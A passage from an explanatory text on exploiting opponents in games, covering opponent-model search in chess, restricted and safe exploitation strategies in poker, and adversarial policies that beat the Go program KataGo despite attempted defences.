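In larger games the double guarantee is impossible in general. Handina and colleagues construct a game in which no method can achieve it against every no-regret learner, or even against every no-swap-regret learner. A learner that only has to avoid regret over the whole game can behave misleadingly for long stretches and steer a no-regret optimiser away from the actions that would make the Stackelberg strategy worthwhile.

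Requiring the learner to have low regret over every stretch of $\phi$ rounds doesn't always help. In some games, checking whether the advice is good takes a number of rounds of order $\phi$ times the product of the players' numbers of actions. In that time the optimiser could have found the Stackelberg strategy without advice.

Handina and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee against such learners. The optimiser tries the advice, checks the results and returns to a regret-minimising rule if they are poor. Its payoff is then at least as high as in some approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play that can result when both players use no-regret rules. Against some learners, with some advice, its payoff is strictly higher. In a simulation of rangers protecting elephants from poachers, the method benefited from a correct payoff matrix and switched to safer play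 when the matrix was wrong.

These guarantees offer little to an optimiser who wants to exploit an opponent in a zero-sum game. In such a game, the Stackelberg strategy and every coarse correlated equilibrium earn the optimiser only the value of the game, which a max-min strategy guarantees without any advice. To earn more, the optimiser needs advice about how the learner's rule reacts from round to round, which Handina and colleagues' measure of error does not account for.

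## Opponent models in chess, poker and Go

Chess, poker and Go have too many positions for an optimiser to plan a whole game against its opponent in advance. When it looks ahead, it can still use the reply this opponent would give instead of the best reply.

### Searching with the opponent's own evaluation

A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an *evaluation function*, a rule that estimates who is winning and by how much. Minimax search then works backwards from these scores, taking the highest-scoring move on the program's turns and assuming the lowest-scoring reply on the opponent's. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that this assumes the opponent has the same knowledge as the program. Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, object that such a program plays the same way against a novice as against an expert.

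In *Opponent-model search*, Iida, Uiterwijk and van den Herik (1993) gave the program the opponent's evaluation function as well as its own. Let $e(s)$ be the optimiser's score for a position $s$ and $o(s)$ the opponent's score, both from the optimiser's side, so the opponent prefers low scores. For each position, the search computes the value $w$ that the opponent believes it is worth and the value $v$ that the optimiser expects to get from it.

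- Where the search stops, $v(s) = e(s)$ and $w(s) = o(s)$.
- On the optimiser's turn, $v(s)$ is the highest $v$ among the next positions, and $w(s)$ is the highest $w$.
- On the opponent's turn, $w(s)$ is the lowest $w$ among the next positions, and $v(s) = v(s^*)$, where $s^*$ is the position with that lowest $w$.

Only the last rule differs from minimax. The opponent picks its move using its own scores, and the result is then evaluated using the optimiser's scores.

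Suppose the optimiser can offer a pawn as bait or make a quiet move. The opponent only counts the pieces left on the board after its reply, while the optimiser looks further ahead. With scores in pawns:

| Optimiser's move | Opponent's reply | Opponent's score | Optimiser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the pawn | Take it | −1 | +4 |
| Offer the pawn | Decline it | 0 | −2 |
| Quiet move | First reply | 0 | 0 |
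| Quiet move | Second reply | +1 | +1 |

An opponent that takes the pawn loses a rook, worth five pawns, a few moves later. Minimax rates offering the pawn at −2 and the quiet move at 0, so it plays the quiet move. Opponent-model search predicts that the opponent will take the pawn, because −1 is lower than 0, and rates the offer at +4.

If the opponent model and the optimiser's own scores are right, the optimiser never does worse by using the model than by using minimax, for the same reason that $\min_x f(x, A(x))$ can't exceed the min-max value.

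In this recursion, the opponent believes that the optimiser shares its evaluation function. Carmel and Markovitch's M\* algorithm drops that assumption. They define a player as a strategy together with a model of the opponent, and that model is itself a player with its own model, and so on. The opponent may therefore be wrong about the optimiser, and the optimiser can exploit that too. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Gao, Iida and others studied a version in which the opponent and the optimiser search to different depths.

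Opponent-model search needs more computation than minimax mainly because it can prune less. Minimax programs save most of their work by abandoning a move as soon as they find one good reply to it. In the example, a minimax program that has already rated the quiet move at 0 can stop examining the pawn offer once it finds that declining leads to −2. Opponent-model search has to examine the other replies too, because the opponent might prefer one of them. In *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996), Carmel and Markovitch show that pruning is impossible in general, and prove a condition under which the search can still skip some branches. Pruning works, for example, when the two evaluation functions can never differ by much, because any reply the opponent prefers to one that is bad for the optimiser then can't be very good for the optimiser.

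### When the search has the wrong model

If the opponent in the example looks further ahead than the optimiser assumes, it declines the pawn and the optimiser gets −2 instead of 0. An optimiser that is unsure can weigh the two cases by their probabilities. Offering the pawn is better on average if the opponent has more than a 1/3 chance of being short-sighted.

Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik build this calculation into the search in *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*. The optimiser has several opponent models and assigns each a probability. On the opponent's turn, the search finds the reply each model would choose and averages the optimiser's values for those replies, weighted by the models' probabilities. If the opponent has a 40% chance of being short-sighted, the pawn offer is worth 0.4. If the chance is 30%, the offer is worth −0.2, so the optimiser makes the quiet move.

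Even a perfect model of the opponent can do harm if the optimiser misjudges positions. Suppose a position is worth −3 to the optimiser, but its own evaluation function gives +3, while the opponent's function correctly gives −3. A minimax program assumes that the opponent will avoid a position worth +3 to the program, so the mistake rarely affects its choice of move. Opponent-model search correctly predicts that the opponent will head for the position and steers towards it because it scores the position as +3. Donkers calls such positions attractors in ERCIM News, and describes a condition on the evaluation functions, admissibility, that rules them out. Trials in chess and two other board games, Lines of Action and Bao, succeeded only under "severe prerequisites". Donkers considers the version with several opponent models the most promising, although it needs a lot of computing.

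*Know your Enemy* (2023) uses opponent models in Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs. A search that always follows a fixed prediction of the opponents' moves can't converge to the best strategy if the real opponents behave differently, no matter how long it runs. The paper's remedy is to search all the moves of one chosen opponent and use the model for the others.

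How much a wrong model matters also depends on the search method. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, varied the accuracy of the opponent model in a simple real-time strategy game. They compared *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the promising ones, with an evolutionary method that improves a whole sequence of moves by trial and error. The evolutionary method was much more sensitive to the model's accuracy.

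### Restricted responses in poker

In poker, an opponent's strategy is the probability of each action for every combination of cards and bets, and the optimiser can estimate these probabilities by watching the opponent play. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested a program that plays a best response to such an estimate. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{18}$ states, and reduced it to about 6 billion by treating similar hands as identical.

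Each model of a poker program typically came from counting the program's decisions over 5 million hands against a player that called and raised at random. The best response to each model won a lot against the modelled program but usually lost to other programs, sometimes heavily. For example, the best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand against it, whereas always folding loses 750. The best responses to the other six modelled programs all lost to A60.

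Johanson and colleagues therefore looked for a strategy that does well if the model is right and not too badly if it is wrong. Imagine that the opponent follows the model $\sigma$ with probability $c$ and otherwise plays however it likes. A *restricted Nash response* is an equilibrium strategy for the optimiser in this modified game. If $u(x,y)$ is the optimiser's average payoff, the strategy maximises

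$$c\,u(x,\sigma) + (1-c)\min_y u(x,y) .$$

The number $c$ is the optimiser's confidence in the model. With $c = 0$ the result is a max-min strategy, and with $c = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

If such a strategy can lose at most $\varepsilon$ below the value of the game, it is also the best choice for anyone who sets $\varepsilon$ as the limit on possible losses. Any strategy within that limit that earned more against the model would score higher in the formula, but the restricted response already has the highest score. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed looking for the best response among strategies with a limited worst-case loss, but computing it directly was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. The restricted response needs only a standard equilibrium solver, and each one took Johanson and colleagues less than a day on a single processor.

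### Matching pennies with a 60% model

Suppose the model in matching pennies is the earlier opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, against whom an optimiser that shows heads with probability $(1+d)/2$ earns $0.2d$ and risks losing $|d|$. For $d \ge 0$, the formula becomes

$$0.2cd - (1-c)d = (1.2c - 1)\,d .$$

Leaning towards tails never helps. When $c$ is below 5/6, the bracket is negative and the best choice is $d = 0$, an even mix. When $c$ is above 5/6, the best choice is $d = 1$, always heads. At exactly 5/6, every $d$ from 0 to 1 is equally good.

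The threshold depends on what the opponent can do in its free rounds. If $c$ is at most 5/6, it can show enough tails in them to bring its overall share of heads down to half. At $c = 5/6$ it has to show tails in every free round, and above that its share of heads stays above half whatever it does. Once the optimiser switches to heads, it earns 0.2 a round if the model is right and can lose 1 a round if it is wrong. If the model shows heads 90% of the time, the threshold is 5/9 and the optimiser earns 0.8 a round when the model is right.

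In matching pennies, exploiting an opponent less reduces the possible gain and the possible loss in proportion. Larger games usually offer a better trade-off, because an opponent makes many different mistakes and some are safer to exploit than others. For example, a player might play two games of matching pennies side by side against a modelled opponent who shows heads 90% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. If the player's confidence in the model is between 5/9 and 5/6, the restricted response always shows heads in the first game and mixes evenly in the second. It earns 0.8 against the model and can lose 1. The full best response earns 1.0 and can lose 2, so the restricted response keeps 80% of the gain and halves the possible loss.

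### What restricted responses won

Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker. As they lowered the confidence from 1, the worst-case loss fell sharply while the gain against the model fell only a little. They then chose the confidence for each opponent so that the worst-case loss in the shrunken game was about 100 units a hand. They played the resulting strategies in the full game. The table gives the results for four of the seven modelled programs. The "worst" columns show each strategy's lowest result against the other programs in the test, including a near-equilibrium program.

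| Modelled program | Best response: against it | Best response: worst | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: worst | Near-equilibrium program: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 | 68 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the possible winnings against the very weak programs A60 and A80, but still won six to seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program. Against S1399 they gave up almost nothing. S1239 is a similar program to S1399, made by the same method with a different amount of computing. The best response to S1239 won 91 units a hand from S1399, while the restricted response to S1239 won 106, close to the 112 that the response designed for S1399 won.

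An optimiser rarely has a model of the exact program it will meet. Johanson and colleagues therefore prepared responses to four programs and let a bandit algorithm choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands, much as an optimiser can choose among plans for a family of learning rules. They tested this combination on two programs they hadn't modelled, both from a 2006 competition. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it used restricted responses, but did poorly with ordinary best responses.

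### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the loss in each round, but an optimiser that can lose $\varepsilon$ a round can lose $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ rounds. *Safe exploitation* is stricter and requires the optimiser to average at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that exploitation was impossible under this condition. They disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015).

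Their method depends on *gifts*. An opponent gives a gift when it plays something that isn't a best response to one of the optimiser's max-min strategies, because the optimiser then earns more than the value by playing that strategy. The optimiser keeps a running account $k$ of what it has gained, starting at zero. In each round it plays the strategy $x_t$ that does best against its model of the opponent, among all strategies with a worst-case payoff of at least $V - k$. After seeing the opponent's action $a_t$, it updates the account:

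$$k \leftarrow k + u(x_t, a_t) - V .$$

The optimiser never risks more than $k$, so $k$ can't go below zero. After $T$ rounds the optimiser's expected total payoff is $TV + k$, which is at least $TV$. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this algorithm "Risk What You've Won in Expectation".

In matching pennies, both of the opponent's actions are best responses to the even mix, so the account stays at zero and the optimiser can play only the even mix. An opponent who shows heads 60% of the time therefore loses nothing on average to safe exploitation, even if the optimiser knows the exact percentage.

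If the opponent also has a third action that gives the optimiser 1 whichever side the optimiser shows, and plays it once by mistake, the account rises to 1 and the optimiser can show heads for certain in the next round. If the opponent then goes back to showing heads 60% of the time, the account goes up by 1 with probability 0.6 and down by 1 with probability 0.4. With probability 2/3 it eventually falls to zero, and the optimiser returns to the even mix with nothing lost. With probability 1/3 it never reaches zero, so the single mistake lets the optimiser exploit the opponent's bias towards heads for the rest of the game, gaining 0.2 a round on average.

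The account must use the average payoff of the optimiser's mixed strategy against the opponent's action, not the actual result, which depends partly on luck. Suppose an optimiser in ordinary matching pennies mixes evenly in the first round. In the second, it shows heads for certain if it won the first and mixes evenly again if it lost. An opponent who always shows tails in the second round takes a penny from it half the time and breaks even on average otherwise, so the optimiser loses half a penny on average.

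McCracken and Bowling's earlier method also adjusted its allowance according to results, but added a small extra amount each round, such as $\beta/t$ in round $t$ for a constant $\beta$. These amounts add up to about $\beta\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, so the loss per round tends to zero as the game gets longer, but the optimiser can still end a game of fixed length below the value. Another of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms plays a max-min strategy until the account covers the entire worst-case loss of a full best response, and only then exploits the opponent.

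In real poker, a player's cards stay hidden when it folds, so the optimiser often can't tell whether the fold was a mistake and can count only the gifts it is sure of. Two-player no-limit hold'em also has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to compute an exact max-min strategy. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety relative to the worst-case payoff of the optimiser's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise requires only that adapting to the opponent doesn't make the optimiser more exploitable. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) allows a fixed loss per hand relative to the starting strategy, and applies the same limit to hands that the optimiser plays only to learn about its opponent.

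### Testing whether there is anything to exploit

An optimiser can also check first whether its opponent is playing the equilibrium. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) combines two statistical tests. The first compares how often the player chose each action with the equilibrium frequencies. The second counts *runs*, unbroken stretches of the same action, to check whether the choices are independent from round to round. In 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a player choosing at random produces about 34 runs, give or take 3. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors passes the frequency test but produces 50 runs and so fails the second test.

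Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. It rejected random play for 195 of them. Of these, 168 failed only the runs test, 17 failed only the frequency test and 10 failed both. An optimiser who only counted how often these people chose each action would have missed most of the patterns.

Fifty rounds are too few to detect small biases, so the data don't show that the other 305 players, or 61%, were following the equilibrium strategy, as Ganzfried concludes. A player who independently chooses rock with 40% probability in each round, and the other two actions with 30% each, would fail the frequency test only about 8% of the time, yet an opponent who always played paper would win 0.1 a round on average from that player.

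A test also can't protect the optimiser from an opponent who plays badly on purpose and then changes strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes a method that combines testing with a limit on losses. It tracks how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when a confidence interval lies well away from the equilibrium frequency, and it assumes the smallest difference that fits the interval. From this model it computes restricted responses with different levels of confidence. Before playing any of them, it calculates the exact worst-case loss and rejects the strategy if the loss exceeds 0.15 chips a hand.

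Against 24 deliberately flawed opponents, the method earned about 0.21 chips a hand above the value of the game by the end of 800 hands, compared with 1.17 for an exact best response. A simpler method, which tossed a coin each hand to choose between equilibrium play and a full best response to the same model, earned about 0.23 but could have lost 2.04 a hand, nearly 14 times the limit. When the modelled opponent is almost at equilibrium, many actions are nearly tied, and a full best response picks one of them every time, which a good opponent can punish.

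The limit also held against an opponent that played badly until the optimiser responded and then switched to a best response. The optimiser lost 0.009 chips a hand, whereas the same method without a limit lost 1.25.

This caution slows learning. Detecting that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each situation. Among 12 opponents whose small errors were spread over many decisions, the method acted against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

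### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo is a Go program whose neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search is usually given in *visits* per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Nobody can compute a best response to such a program, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a neural network to find a good one. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. KataGo itself stayed fixed throughout. They changed the usual training method, in which a program plays against itself, in two ways:

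- The new program, the *adversary*, played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it asked KataGo's network what KataGo would play, instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary.

The second change is to search using the opponent's own network as the opponent model. The faster version predicts KataGo's moves from the network alone, without its search. An accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

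The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 88% of games when it used the accurate model and 15% when it used the one that needed less computing.

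Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version, so they trained another. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It used about 14% of KataGo's training computing, and it also beats the original KataGo without the ban on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
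|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits, and more visits didn't help. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games while still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. The weakness is more widespread than those figures suggest. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without computer help. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head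 start.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

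Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training the adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

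| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
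| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack that doesn't involve a ring of stones, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture under the rules. Training the adversary that learned this attack took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. After each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo with a moderate amount of search usually beat every earlier adversary. But it learned to handle particular rings without learning the general lesson, which human beginners pick up easily. Image classifiers that resist only the attack they trained on have the same problem.

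The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never see the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, but in their nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to resist them.

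They also suggest updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it. All these adversaries trained against a frozen copy of their opponent, and an opponent that kept learning would change while the adversary trained.
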